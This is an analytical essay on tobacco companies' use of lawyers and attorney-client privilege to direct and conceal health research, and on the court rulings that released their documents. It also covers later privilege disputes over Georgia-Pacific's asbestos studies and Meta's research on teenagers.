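Philip Morris distanced itself from its biological research before the work began. In 1969 Wakeham proposed an in-house laboratory to test smoke on animals, including for cancer. Cullman had "serious reservations", but in February 1970 he accepted the idea of contract research in Europe, which he thought carried relatively little risk of "unattractive repercussions in this country". Two months later Wakeham recommended buying INBIFO, a research laboratory in Cologne, where the company could carry out work it was "reluctant to do" in the United States.

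Philip Morris bought the laboratory through a Swiss subsidiary, and from 1972 it used a Swedish professor as an intermediary. In 1977, when a researcher in Switzerland suggested sending samples directly to Cologne, Seligman reminded him that the company had "gone to great pains to eliminate any written contact". Court papers later attributed a set of undated handwritten instructions to the company scientist Thomas Osdene. The instructions allowed telexes because they would be destroyed. Important letters were to go to the writer's home, where he would act on them and destroy them.

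INBIFO studied sidestream smoke, which comes off the burning end of a cigarette and makes up most second-hand smoke. In 1982 its scientists reported that it took two to four times as much mainstream smoke, the kind a smoker inhales, to match sidestream smoke's effects on rats, such as changes in weight and breathing. The laboratory produced more than 800 reports on sidestream smoke between 1981 and 1989, but apparently published no paper on the subject until 1994.

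Executives and scientists wrote the surviving plans for this arrangement. Lawyers appear more clearly in 1990, when Philip Morris asked Shook, Hardy & Bacon whether documents in Cologne were immune from discovery. The firm advised that they were not. Three years later its lawyers still seemed to take some comfort in practical obstacles for an opponent, although these gave no grounds for privilege. The records were mostly on computers and in German, and Philip Morris returned product reports to the laboratory after reading them.

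The company did allow one sensitive project at its research centre in Richmond, Virginia. Victor DeNoble, a psychologist, studied nicotine there from 1980 and found that rats would press a lever to inject themselves with it, a common sign that a drug can be addictive. He told a House subcommittee in April 1994 that the company had made him withdraw a paper from a scientific journal. In April 1984 managers closed his laboratory and told him to kill the animals. By his account, they were worried that the research could hurt the company in lawsuits.

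DeNoble's testimony is direct evidence of what his managers did and told him. The claim that lawyers ordered the closure is an inference, with some support. William Dunn, a senior Philip Morris scientist, wrote in March 1980 that the industry's position in defending against claims by smokers' families was that it knew of no relationship between smoking and disease and did no work on "biological systems" in its laboratories. The Richmond experiments, in which rats injected themselves with nicotine, plainly contradicted that position. Work at a laboratory in Cologne with a different name also contradicted it, but less visibly.

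### How far did the lawyers' control go?

In *Tobacco industry lawyers as “disease vectors”*, Guardino and Daynard (2007) examined lawyers' involvement across the industry, using an online archive of formerly secret company documents, court transcripts, legal cases and published articles. They found that lawyers had gauged company scientists' beliefs and tried to influence them, vetted in-house research, and told scientists not to publish potentially damaging results. Lawyers had also manufactured grounds for claiming privilege and helped to conceal documents. Guardino and Daynard thought much of this had little or nothing to do with practising law.

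They looked for examples, so their findings can show that such things happened at several companies, but not how common they were. They also concluded that tobacco-related diseases had spread partly because of the lawyers. That is plausible, but it depends on what smokers, doctors and regulators would have done with the missing information, which no one can determine from the companies' files.

Some people inside the companies complained of the same thing at the time. A handwritten April 1978 note from Lorillard's files said the industry had "again abdicated" the direction of its research to the lawyers. A 104-page internal memo from 1985 described how lawyers at R.J. Reynolds had restricted what its scientists could study and publish over about 30 years. According to the Los Angeles Times' *RJR Lawyers Quashed Research, Memo Says*, the suppressed work included a scientist's method for removing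 carbon monoxide from cigarette smoke. If so, the lawyers' caution held back a possible improvement to cigarettes as well as evidence against them.

David Bernick, a defence lawyer at the Minnesota trial, complained that the state was taking documents out of context and denied that there was evidence that lawyers had cleansed the files. Judge Kessler took a much harsher view in the later racketeering case, writing that lawyers "directed scientists as to what research they should and should not undertake" (quoted in Discover's *Seven Days to Go*). She also found that the companies had suppressed and terminated research and destroyed scientific reports, partly to protect themselves in litigation, according to Blackstone Today's *DOJ's RICO win against tobacco* (2009). She attributed these acts to "different Defendants, at different times", so her findings support the general pattern but do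 not establish what happened to the boxes in Brown & Williamson's basement.

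## How did the privileged tobacco documents become public?

Before 1994, Brown & Williamson had handed over only 1,350 pages of documents in all the lawsuits against it, and BAT had handed over none, according to Ciresi and colleagues, who later obtained millions of pages from each company in Minnesota. The papers that revealed most about the lawyers' role were harder to get because the companies claimed privilege for them. A paralegal leaked some. Courts ordered the release of others, at first a few hundred at a time and then about 39,000 at once, but judges disagreed about the legal grounds for release.

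### Haines v. Liggett Group

*Haines* was a smoking lawsuit in federal court in New Jersey. The parties disputed whether privilege covered documents about the special projects, the research that lawyers selected and the Council for Tobacco Research paid for. A special master reviewed more than 1,500 documents and found that attorney-client privilege protected them. A magistrate judge, who handles pretrial disputes in federal courts, agreed and added that the crime-fraud exception did not apply.

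District Judge H. Lee Sarokin reversed that ruling in 1992 under the crime-fraud exception. He thought there was enough initial evidence of a fraud on the public, and that the lawyers' communications had furthered it. After reading some of the documents privately, he wrote that they "speak for themselves in a voice filled with disdain for the consuming public". In his view, the companies had used the reputation of the council and its independent board to publicise research that lawyers had picked to cast doubt on the link between smoking and disease. He also found that they had hidden potentially adverse results under the "special projects" label and had intentionally used privilege to prevent disclosure.

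The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, vacated the order later that year on procedural grounds, without deciding whether there had been a fraud. Sarokin had considered material outside the magistrate judge's record, which a district judge reviewing this kind of ruling was not allowed to do. The appeals court also held that a party must have the chance to present evidence and argument before losing its privilege under the crime-fraud exception.

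At the companies' request, the court then removed Sarokin from the case because of his opinion's opening passage, which said the industry "may be the king of concealment and disinformation". The plaintiff's lawyers, worn down by ten years of tobacco litigation, asked to withdraw in 1993. According to Boyle, the trial court refused, and the case had no reported activity afterwards. No one ever settled whether the 1,500 documents were privileged.

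### The paralegal's copies

Merrell Williams, a paralegal for a law firm that represented Brown & Williamson, secretly copied about 4,000 pages of papers belonging to the company and BAT. The firm sued him in Kentucky in 1993 and obtained a court order forbidding him to disclose them. In May 1994 a box of copies nevertheless arrived at the office of Stanton Glantz, a tobacco researcher at the University of California, San Francisco. The sender gave his name as "Mr. Butts", a cigarette character in the comic strip *Doonesbury*.

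Brown & Williamson tried to get the papers back. It subpoenaed two members of Congress, Henry Waxman and Ron Wyden. In *Maddox v. Williams* (1994), Judge Harold Greene refused to enforce the subpoenas, and the D.C. Circuit upheld his decision the next year because the Constitution protects legislators' work from such demands. The company also sued the University of California. In May 1995 a San Francisco judge, Stuart Pollak, declined to order the university to return its set because the papers were already in circulation and concerned public health. The university's library put the papers on the Internet that summer, and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* devoted an issue to them.

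None of this ended the company's privilege. Janet Sackman, the former smoker suing Liggett in New York, later offered the court a memo that had come from Williams. Ernest Pepples, Brown & Williamson's general counsel, had written it in September 1978. According to Boyle (1997), there seemed to be no factual dispute that Williams had given the memo to his own lawyer, Richard Scruggs, in return for cash and property. Boyle struck it from the evidence even though the public could read it, holding that a company does not waive privilege when someone steals a document and publishes it.

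The leak still helped plaintiffs by giving them a better idea of what to ask for. Many observers thought the leaked papers, together with earlier disclosures in New Jersey, had made further discovery almost pointless. The companies offered Minnesota only what they had already produced elsewhere, and the state rejected the offer.

### Sackman and Burton

The 123 special project documents that Boyle read in Sackman's case had also been disputed in *Haines*, where the New Jersey special master and magistrate judge found them privileged. In March 1996, Boyle ordered Liggett to produce them because they contained no legal advice and the companies had not created them mainly for litigation.

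Boyle gave two further reasons, either of which would have overridden a valid attorney-client privilege. Under New York law, a strong public policy can override that privilege, and he thought protecting public health qualified. He also found probable cause to believe that the special projects were a fraud on the public and that the documents had furthered it.

This order lasted about two months. In May 1996 the district judge, Arthur Spatt, dismissed Sackman's fraud claim and vacated the order so that Boyle could reconsider it. He also allowed the council and four other cigarette companies to argue for keeping the papers private. Liggett then found 182 special project documents it had not previously listed, bringing the total to 305.

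In 1997 Boyle again ordered disclosure, this time of all 305 documents, apart from passages on unrelated subjects. The new documents had strengthened his view of the projects' purpose. Lawyers had favoured researchers likely to generate good publicity through articles and speeches, and the industry had paid for testimony separately. Not every document fitted this view, as one lawyer had written that a proposal seemed to have little benefit unless it might be useful in litigation, but Boyle treated help in lawsuits as "merely an incidental benefit".

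However, Boyle withdrew his crime-fraud finding. The other companies had submitted more than 100 letters in which the council told special project researchers to word any acknowledgment of their funding so that readers would not confuse the project with the board's ordinary grants. Boyle concluded that Sackman had not shown probable cause of an intention to deceive.

The letters are evidence of what the council intended, but weaker evidence of what readers understood. The published credits named a "special project" of the council without explaining the term. In November 1997 a Washington State court considered the same issue and decided that the chance of misleading the public was great enough to support an inference of fraud.

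In *Burton v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co.* (1997), a federal court in Kansas also ordered the company to produce several documents. A magistrate judge first noted inconsistencies in what Reynolds had submitted. On reconsideration, he wrote that its lawyers' representations were "clearly contrary to any reasonable application" of attorney-client privilege or work-product protection, as Ciresi and colleagues quote him. The ruling therefore rested on the same ground that survived in *Sackman*, that the documents had never qualified for protection. A plaintiff can make this argument without proving fraud.

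### Liggett breaks ranks

Liggett, by far the smallest of the cigarette makers Minnesota had sued, settled with the state in the spring of 1997 and, as a condition, gave up all its claims of privilege. The other companies objected to the release of about 2,400 of Liggett's documents. They said the documents belonged to a joint defence, in which companies with a common legal interest share confidential material without losing protection, and that Liggett could not waive a privilege it shared.

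Gehan, the special master in the case, agreed with the other companies about the law. The companies had defended smoking lawsuits together since 1954, and Liggett's own general counsel had described the arrangement under oath. The arrangement did not need a written agreement, and no member could waive the joint privilege alone. Liggett's surrender therefore did not give Minnesota access to the shared files.

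A joint privilege protects only material that was already privileged, and it is subject to the same exceptions. By objecting, the other companies put these claims before a judge who was already suspicious of them. Liggett itself was still withholding special project papers from Sackman that June.

### Minnesota's 230,000 privilege claims

Minnesota and the insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota sued the industry in August 1994 to recover the cost of treating smokers. Their first important victory over the companies' confidentiality claims concerned indexes of millions of documents about smoking and health, which the companies' lawyers had been compiling since the 1980s. Reynolds said its index had cost $90 million. The companies claimed the indexes were work product.

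Judge Kenneth Fitzpatrick agreed that lawyers had prepared the companies' document indexes for litigation. He still ordered the companies to hand over the basic entries, such as dates, authors, recipients and titles, because the plaintiffs had a substantial need for them and could not recreate them without undue hardship. He calculated that five lawyers working 12-hour days, spending a minute on each page, would need nine years to read the nine million pages then expected. The companies appealed as far as the U.S. Supreme Court and lost in 1996.

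The companies eventually claimed privilege for more than 230,000 documents, but their privilege logs described many of them poorly. Reynolds described the subject of over 6,800 documents only in phrases such as "scientific research" or "smoking and health issues". By the plaintiffs' count, more than 19,000 of Reynolds's claims, about 40%, concerned research into smoking and health. Philip Morris listed over 5,000 documents that its leading scientists had written or received. In November 1996 Fitzpatrick declined to rule that the companies had waived privilege by keeping such poor logs. He warned them to describe their documents properly, but according to Ciresi and colleagues they did not.

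#### Categories and samples

On May 9, 1997, Fitzpatrick found that the plaintiffs had made an initial case for the crime-fraud exception. He reasoned that a manufacturer has a duty to research its product's safety and to warn customers about what it finds. The cigarette companies had publicly promised to do such research and then played down the dangers. He thought they could not use favourable health research in their publicity while claiming privilege for unfavourable research. Following the appeals court in *Haines*, he gave the companies a chance to rebut these findings at a hearing before Gehan.

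He also had to decide how to check so many claims. He estimated that at five minutes a document, one person would need 12,500 working hours, or more than six years. That estimate assumed 150,000 documents, and 230,000 would have taken more than nine years. He therefore had the documents sorted by subject so that each category could be ruled on from a sample. The companies refused to propose any categories, so he adopted the plaintiffs' list of 12, which became 14 when one category was divided into three.

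In September 1997, Gehan rejected the privilege claims for five categories of the Liggett documents and upheld them for nine. The table lists the five categories for which he rejected the claims and two of those for which he upheld them.

| Category | Documents sampled | Claim upheld? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents from other lawsuits | All 292 | No | Lawyers were directing research; crime-fraud |
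| Science | 9 of 187 (one missing) | No | No legal advice; crime-fraud |
| Special projects | 27 | No | Crime-fraud |
| Public statements | 4 | No | No legal advice |
| Children | 3 | No | Mostly copies of proposed laws |
| Committee of Counsel and similar groups | 42 | Yes | Lawyers working on a joint defence |
| No lawyer named | 6 of 122 | Yes | Apparently legal advice or work product |

He also upheld the privilege claims for papers on advertising rules, government regulation, additives and the indexing of medical literature. Papers in which lawyers answered a regulator or discussed a pending case stayed private, even if they concerned cigarettes and health. The papers he opened came mostly from lawyers who were choosing research, monitoring it or helping to write public statements. He wrote that if research directors had chosen the safety studies, an opponent could have obtained the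 records, and he saw no reason for a different result when lawyers chose them.

#### What counted as fraud

The companies argued that the plaintiffs had to prove every element of traditional common-law fraud, including that someone had relied on a false statement. Gehan rejected this argument. Minnesota's consumer protection statute forbids deceptive practices in selling goods even if they fool no one. He asked whether the companies had more likely than not engaged in criminal or fraudulent conduct, and whether their lawyers had furthered it or been closely involved in it. He counted failing to do appropriate safety research as fraudulent conduct, along with failing to warn customers if the results were unfavorable.

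Under that definition, the companies lost on everything except the grants that scientists had reviewed. Gehan found it improbable that all of them had happened to do no significant research of their own. Meanwhile, they had kept telling the public that the case against smoking was unproven. He concluded that blocking the inquiry would harm justice more than frank talks between the companies and their lawyers would help it.

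Gehan disagreed with Boyle largely because of how Gehan defined fraud. Boyle required only probable cause, usually an easier standard than Gehan's "more likely than not", yet he found too little evidence. Boyle was looking for an intention to deceive readers about who had funded the research, while Gehan considered the industry's whole conduct over four decades, under a broader statute.

A weakness in Gehan's approach is that a company that fails to study its product may be negligent without being fraudulent. If negligence were enough to trigger the exception, it would threaten privileged advice in many ordinary injury cases. The tobacco companies' position was worse because they had publicly promised to do the research and had let lawyers control much of it. A company that had made no such promise would have a better argument against Gehan's reasoning.

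Fitzpatrick adopted the recommendations with minor changes in December 1997 and ordered the release of 834 Liggett documents. He also found that the companies had abused the privilege process and deserved to lose these claims as a penalty. He wondered whether they had claimed privilege for plainly unprotected papers to build a bigger "haystack" in which to hide their "needles". At almost the same time, the companies gave the Liggett documents to Representative Thomas Bliley, who had subpoenaed them, and he put most of them on the Internet.

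#### The release of 39,000 documents

The special master had meanwhile turned to the other companies' 230,000 documents. In October 1997 he held four days of hearings, at which the companies called no witnesses. They submitted more than 1,000 pages of argument and 50 boxes of supporting material, much of which only he was allowed to see. He told them in advance which documents he had drawn at random so that they could defend their privilege claim for each one, but they withdrew many of those claims instead. The plaintiffs objected that the withdrawals would distort the sample, and he kept the affected documents in it.

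One dispute concerned more than 2,500 scientific reports by Frank Colby, a long-serving scientist at Reynolds. The company said he had written them as a consultant to its legal department. Colby testified that his smoking and health analysis "was channeled through the lawyers mostly", and he did not support the claim that he had prepared it only for them. The plaintiffs argued that the company had merely passed ordinary research through its lawyers.

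The special master issued his 144-page second report on February 10, 1998, several weeks into the trial. He recommended releasing about 39,000 documents from four categories: those from other lawsuits or chosen by the plaintiffs, science, special projects, and public statements. According to Ciresi and colleagues, he found that lawyers had often acted as scientists, administrators or publicists, so privilege had never applied. Where research did qualify as ordinary work product, he found that the plaintiffs had shown substantial need for it, because the companies were disputing in court that smoking caused disease while withholding research that might prove it did. He concluded that even documents with a valid claim fell within the crime-fraud exception if they were closely enough related to the deception. He also found, on evidence the companies had not rebutted, that they had probably agreed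 among themselves to avoid or cut back research on smoking and health.

The 39,000 documents were about 17% of those the companies had withheld. Fitzpatrick adopted the recommendations on March 7, and the companies asked higher courts to stop the release. The Minnesota Court of Appeals refused on March 17. The state's supreme court briefly suspended the order but let it stand on March 27, and the U.S. Supreme Court denied a further stay on April 6. The plaintiffs had the documents by the next day. The companies also delivered them to Bliley under a second congressional subpoena, and the House Commerce Committee put nearly all of them online that year.

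The companies settled on May 8, just before the jury was due to begin deliberating. They agreed to pay the state an estimated $6.1 billion over 25 years and Blue Cross $469 million over five. The release was probably not the only reason they settled, because the jury had already heard months of other evidence.

### What the companies had withheld

Some of the released documents had little to do with legal advice. In the 1950s Alan Rodgman, a scientist at Reynolds, wrote a series of reports on the health effects of smoking. One of them appears in the privilege log as work done "at the request of the legal department" to help lawyers advise on "a smoking and health issue". Its title was "Lung Cancer - Smoking Studies". Rodgman wrote it in 1955, and the plaintiffs received it in 1998.

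Ciresi and colleagues concede that the Rodgman reports look fairly innocuous today. They argue that disclosure in the 1950s would have had dramatic effects, because the Surgeon General did not conclude that smoking caused lung cancer in men until 1964. They may overstate the effect, since several outside researchers had already published evidence of the link. A smoker suing in 1960 would have found the reports useful mainly as proof of what Reynolds knew.

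Another document, a memo by Reynolds's outside lawyers at Jones, Day, Reavis & Pogue, described how the company's legal department had treated its scientists. Claude Teague, who had surveyed the cancer literature for the company in about 1953, recalled that Henry Ramm, its general counsel, had advised collecting and destroying the copies of his survey, though some survived. In the mid-1960s James Fredrickson, who was identifying cancer-causing nitrosamines in smoke, received instructions to keep his results in his laboratory notebooks and write no final report. The memo also recorded that Willard Bright, when introduced as the company's senior scientist, joked that Ramm was the senior scientist instead.

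The lawyers who wrote this memo were preparing to defend Reynolds, so they had no reason to exaggerate its misconduct. But they were repeating scientists' recollections of events many years earlier, so the memo is better evidence of a general practice than of exactly what Ramm said.

The released documents also bear on why Philip Morris closed Victor DeNoble's nicotine laboratory in the spring of 1984. In one document, Shook, Hardy & Bacon described its analysis of his work, which concluded that doing and publishing nicotine research "seems ill-advised from a litigation point of view". The firm wrote that one could easily conclude that the analysis had prompted the closure, but it dated the letter enclosing the analysis to July, after the laboratory had shut. If these dates are right, the letter cannot have caused the decision, though lawyers may have given the same advice earlier.

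A Brown & Williamson document raised a new doubt about the council's ordinary grants. According to the document, while William Hoyt was president, the council sent research proposals it considered "dangerous" to the law firm Jacob, Medinger & Finnegan before the scientific board saw them. The firm let many go forward, but the council apparently held others indefinitely or discouraged the scientists from applying. The proposals "of greatest concern" included smoke inhalation in hamsters and the effects of nicotine on unborn rats. In September 1997, Gehan had found no evidence that lawyers influenced these grants, apart from some legal advice. He might have qualified that finding if he had seen this document.

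### Was it fair to rule by category?

The companies' lawyers objected throughout that Fitzpatrick's method would strip protection from documents no judge had read. They argued that privilege belongs to each communication, so due process entitled them to a private review of every document and written findings on each claim they lost. A sample can show that many privilege claims in a category are bad, but not that the claim for a particular letter is.

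The details of the Liggett ruling partly support this objection. Gehan drew nine of the 187 science documents at random, and one could not be found. Six of the other eight were cover letters without the scientific papers they had accompanied. He considered none of the eight privileged, so the claims for all 187 failed. But if 31% of the category had been privileged, a random draw of eight would have missed every privileged document about one time in 20. The categories also overlapped. Document 2005757 was in both the science sample, where the privilege claim failed, and the sample on indexing medical literature, where it succeeded.

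The plaintiffs replied that the companies had created the problem by claiming privilege so widely and describing their documents so badly. The companies' alternative was hardly more precise. Brown & Williamson's lawyer had proposed that the special master begin with about 20 documents, and said "we'll see" about the rest. The plaintiffs argued that due process requires notice and an opportunity to be heard, and that the companies had repeatedly received both. A federal court had already handled documents in batches in litigation over the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. In March 1998 a federal appeals judge also rejected Honda's argument that a trial court had to read every document before applying the crime-fraud exception.

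That is a good answer to the demand to read all 230,000 documents, but a weaker defence of samples as small as eight, and Gehan could have read all 187 science documents in a few days. He did recommend that a judge review each document for relevance and possible redaction before it went into evidence. That would have limited what the jury saw, but it could not restore the privacy of documents the plaintiffs had already read.

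The higher courts never endorsed ruling on the documents by category. The Minnesota Court of Appeals held that the companies had waited too long to challenge the method. The state's supreme court called line-by-line review "an impossibility" but said it was not deciding whether the procedure was proper. *Minnesota v. Philip Morris* is therefore a famous example of the method but not a strong precedent for it.

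### The racketeering judgment and the archive

Fitzpatrick and his special master had decided only whether the plaintiffs could see documents. Because the case settled, no jury in it decided whether the industry had committed fraud. Judge Gladys Kessler decided that question in the federal racketeering case in August 2006, after a trial of about nine months.

Kessler found that lawyers played a central part at every stage of the companies' fraud. They devised its national and international strategy, vetted scientific papers and publicity, and found friendly witnesses, often hiding the witnesses' ties to the industry. They also carried out policies for destroying documents and made baseless claims of privilege. The D.C. Circuit upheld most of her judgment in 2009. Her findings carry more weight than the earlier crime-fraud rulings because both sides had presented their full cases. However,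 no law firm was a defendant, so the lawyers she criticised had not defended themselves as parties.

The Minnesota settlement kept open two depositories, in Minneapolis and in Guildford, England, where the public could read much of the evidence. In November 1998, a settlement with 46 states required the largest tobacco companies to put their documents on websites. In 2002, the University of California, San Francisco, which had posted the Williams papers in 1995, opened a searchable archive of these collections. The archive, now called Truth Tobacco Industry Documents, holds more than 14 million documents.

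The public learned of BAT's Janus experiments in 1994, 16 to 29 years after the work, and Rodgman's 1955 report took 43 years to become public. The companies did not have to release the roughly 190,000 other documents for which they had claimed privilege in Minnesota, but the Minneapolis depository made the seven defendants' privilege logs searchable, so researchers could see how the companies had described what they withheld.

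## Have later companies kept lawyer-directed research private?

Georgia-Pacific, a maker of building products, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, both involved their lawyers in research relevant to lawsuits against them. Georgia-Pacific's in-house counsel helped prepare asbestos studies for scientific journals, and Meta's lawyers advised its researchers on studies of teenagers. Courts made both companies hand over research material, but judges have disagreed about whether Meta must also reveal what its lawyers said.

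### Georgia-Pacific's asbestos studies

Georgia-Pacific once sold a joint compound, a paste for filling the gaps between wallboards, that contained asbestos. In 2005 it began funding studies to help it defend against asbestos lawsuits. Outside scientists recreated the old product and tested how long its fibres lasted in the body and whether they caused disease. In *Matter of New York City Asbestos Litig* (2013), a New York appeals court's ruling on the company's privilege claims, Justice Andrias wrote that the eight resulting papers were intended to cast doubt on whether chrysotile, a common type of asbestos, can cause cancer.

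Stewart Holm, the company's director of toxicology, worked on the studies under a special arrangement as a consultant to its in-house counsel. He co-wrote nearly all of the papers. He and the company's counsel discussed the manuscripts of the other two in long online conferences and suggested revisions.

None of the papers disclosed that a company lawyer had reviewed them before submission. Two falsely stated that Georgia-Pacific "did not participate in the design of the study" or in the analysis or writing. The papers Holm wrote with David Bernstein, the lead author, said only that a company grant had "sponsored" or "supported" the research, but there were no grant proposals, and the company had hired Bernstein by the hour. He had been one of Georgia-Pacific's named expert witnesses since 2009 and had testified for another asbestos defendant, Union Carbide. Georgia-Pacific later corrected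 some of the disclosures but still left out its counsel's part in the work.

People suing Georgia-Pacific asked for every document about the studies. The company produced some and claimed protection for the rest. In 2011 a trial judge confirmed two recommendations by a special master, and the appeals court upheld both in June 2013. The company had to give the plaintiffs the material behind the published studies, including microscope images, raw test data and calculations. It also had to submit its internal communications for the court to review privately and decide whether the crime-fraud exception applied.

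The plaintiffs got the data by showing substantial need, which overcame New York's counterpart to federal work-product protection. They did not have to prove fraud. Repeating the studies would have taken a great deal of time and money, and repeating them exactly might have been impossible. Georgia-Pacific had also admitted that it planned to use the published results in court. Andrias thought it unfair for the company to benefit from its experts' conclusions by "seeding the scientific literature" while using privilege to withhold the data behind them. If the data had stayed private, the company could have cited its journal articles to a jury, and the plaintiffs' experts could not have checked the numbers.

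The appeals court ruled more cautiously on the internal communications. It held that the false disclosure statements were enough for a reasonable person to believe in good faith that a private reading of the communications might reveal evidence of fraud. That standard is lower than the one a party must meet to defeat the privilege itself, and the court did not find that Georgia-Pacific had committed fraud. The special master had already read the company's correspondence with its outside experts and found it privileged. The appeals court did not require Georgia-Pacific, at that stage, to give the plaintiffs any internal communications showing its lawyers' or consultants' notes, comments or opinions.

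The order to produce data covered only studies that Georgia-Pacific had published or was going to publish. If the company had run the same experiments without publishing them, the plaintiffs could still have argued that they needed the data and could not recreate them. But they would have lost the fairness argument, and they might not have known that the experiments existed.

### Four documents about teenagers

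By October 2022, federal courts had begun assigning lawsuits over social media and teenagers' mental health to one judge in northern California. The District of Columbia sued Meta separately a year later under its own consumer protection law. The District's lawyers noticed that in four of the documents Meta produced, Meta researchers discussed what company lawyers had told them. The District pointed these out to Meta in 2025, and Meta took them back as privileged, a step called a clawback.

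Judge Yvonne Williams read the four documents privately and described them in the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, dated October 23, 2025. Researchers had written them between November 2022 and July 2023. In two, they relayed advice to remove portions of research showing that Meta knew of teenagers' developmental vulnerability, because government investigators could use it. The third concerned lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health because the research posed a risk in lawsuits. The fourth recounted legal advice about a presentation researchers planned to give executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content. Williams noted that the lawyers had told researchers to "remove", "block", "limit" and "update" their research.

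These are researchers' accounts of the lawyers' advice, so they are second-hand evidence of what the lawyers meant. Meta did not dispute their accuracy before Williams, but it disputed her reading of them. Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules* reports a statement in which Meta described them as "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions".

Judges in three court systems ruled on the same four documents within nine months.

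| Date | Court | Did the crime-fraud exception apply? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 23, 2025 | D.C. Superior Court | Yes | Probable cause that Meta used the advice to obscure its liability |
| January 5, 2026 | D.C. Superior Court, on Meta's request to reconsider | Yes | The messages were also evidence of consumer fraud |
| January 12, 2026 | Federal court, northern California | No | Versions from before the advice survived |
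| January 15, 2026 | California state court, Los Angeles | No | No showing that Meta destroyed or concealed evidence |
| July 16, 2026 | D.C. Court of Appeals | Left the Superior Court's rulings in place | No clear and indisputable error |

### The ruling in Washington

The District gave Williams three reasons to order disclosure, and she rejected two of them. Meta had described the documents poorly in its privilege log, but she had since read them herself, and both sides broadly accepted that they contained privileged communications. She therefore assumed that they did.

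The District also argued that Meta had waived the privilege. In an October 2021 interview, Meta's president of global affairs had denied that the company commissioned research and then brushed it "under the carpet" if it disliked the implications. Some of the researchers had since given sworn testimony that, according to the District, contradicted their messages. Williams held that neither the interview nor the testimony waived the privilege, because nobody had disclosed specific legal advice and the interview was not an attempt to gain an advantage in a lawsuit. A company can therefore publicly praise its openness about research and still keep its lawyers' advice about that research private. Georgia-Pacific's case differed because the company intended to show its studies to juries.

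Williams accepted the third argument, on crime-fraud. Under D.C. law, the exception also covers other misconduct that is "fundamentally inconsistent with the basic premises of the adversary system". The District had to show probable cause that Meta had consulted its lawyers for help with such misconduct and had misused their advice. Williams found probable cause to believe Meta had "sought and heeded" advice to obscure its liability, because the lawyers gave the advice specifically to limit that liability and did so when the federal litigation over teenagers was already under way.

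She added in a footnote that she was not deciding whether Meta had acted on its lawyers' advice to commit a crime, fraud or misconduct. Press summaries of her order can easily omit that qualification. Probable cause is a low standard, and she applied it to four documents without hearing from the people who wrote them.

Meta asked the judge to reconsider and offered sworn statements about what the messages meant. In January 2026 she declined to consider the new evidence. She told Meta it could not use "sleight of hand" to recharacterise the messages, as Curley (2026) reports in *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*. Her second reason, that the messages were "direct evidence that Meta engaged in a consumer fraud", is weaker. The crime-fraud exception requires that a message helped the company mislead its customers, and a message can be good evidence of the deception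 without having helped.

### The rulings in California

A week later Peter Kang, the magistrate judge handling discovery in the federal cases, reached the opposite result. He agreed with Williams that privilege does not protect a lawyer's advice to destroy evidence or alter it irreversibly. But he asked whether that had happened here, and he considered sworn statements from the employees involved. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) goes through Kang's reasoning document by document.

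The first two documents were about the wording of a proposal for a study called MYST. One researcher had written that "ultimately" nobody changed the language. Meta had already produced seven versions of the study and confirmed that it still had versions of the proposal from before the lawyers' advice. In the third document, Kang found discussion of redesigning the study but nothing about changing or deleting evidence. The fourth was the most awkward for Meta because its lawyers had suggested several edits to a set of slides and the slides changed, though the earlier slides survived.

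Kang rejected the plaintiffs' argument about privilege but ordered Meta to hand over the earlier versions, many of which it had not produced before. He reasoned that the plaintiffs could then compare the drafts and argue whatever they liked about the changes. His ruling depended on the earlier versions existing, so the plaintiffs could try again if they turned out not to exist. Kang ruled similarly in May 2026, when state attorneys general challenged the privilege again over an altered slide deck. He refused to make Meta disclose the lawyers' messages but ordered it to produce the original deck, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026).

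Three days after Kang's January order, the Los Angeles court ruled in a separate group of state lawsuits that a lawyer may advise a client in confidence about "the direction of a client's future research activities", how to characterise the research and whether to publish it. The privilege holds unless the client destroys evidence about the research or conceals it in litigation. The other side may tell a jury what the company studied, how it described its findings and what it chose not to publish, but may not see any legal advice behind those choices.

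The judges disagreed partly because they applied different law. Kang pointed out that he was applying the Ninth Circuit's version of the exception, not the District's. The Ninth Circuit has required proof that the exception more likely than not applies, while Williams needed only probable cause. The judges also had different evidence, because only Kang considered the employees' statements. Finally, they were concerned with different harms. Kang looked for lost evidence, and comparing drafts is a sensible way to check for that. Williams was troubled that lawyers had tried to shape what the research would show, which can happen even if the company keeps every draft.

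### Is it misconduct to advise researchers about risk?

Meta asked the D.C. Court of Appeals for a writ of mandamus, an order that corrects a lower court before a case has ended. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, and NetChoice, an association of online businesses, supported the request in their *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), arguing that Williams had treated ordinary legal advice as misconduct. Lawyers routinely warn clients that an opponent may obtain their documents. They tell employees not to present one person's speculation as the company's conclusion, and not to write things like "this is negligence" when they are not qualified to judge. Such advice is not dishonest merely because it may make a company's liability harder to prove.

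The Chamber and NetChoice also warned that Williams's second reason would threaten the privilege whenever an opponent alleged fraud. They said she had not linked the internal messages to any misleading public statement. They also argued that companies that could not rely on the privilege might stop asking for advice about difficult decisions, or their employees might censor themselves more than a lawyer would have recommended. Lawyers for Civil Justice, which also filed a brief supporting Meta, made a similar point in *Misapplying the Crime-Fraud Exception Threatens the Attorney-Client Privilege*, arguing that the exception requires evidence that the advice itself advanced a crime or fraud.

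The District answered that Meta's lawyers had gone well beyond careful wording, accusing them of blocking research and telling researchers to alter it "to stymie law enforcement investigations". When Meta asked Williams to reconsider, the District also replied that "the cat is out of the bag", according to MLex's *DC opposes Meta motion to reconsider order* (2025). This point is more practical than legal, as Boyle's ruling on the leaked tobacco memo illustrates.

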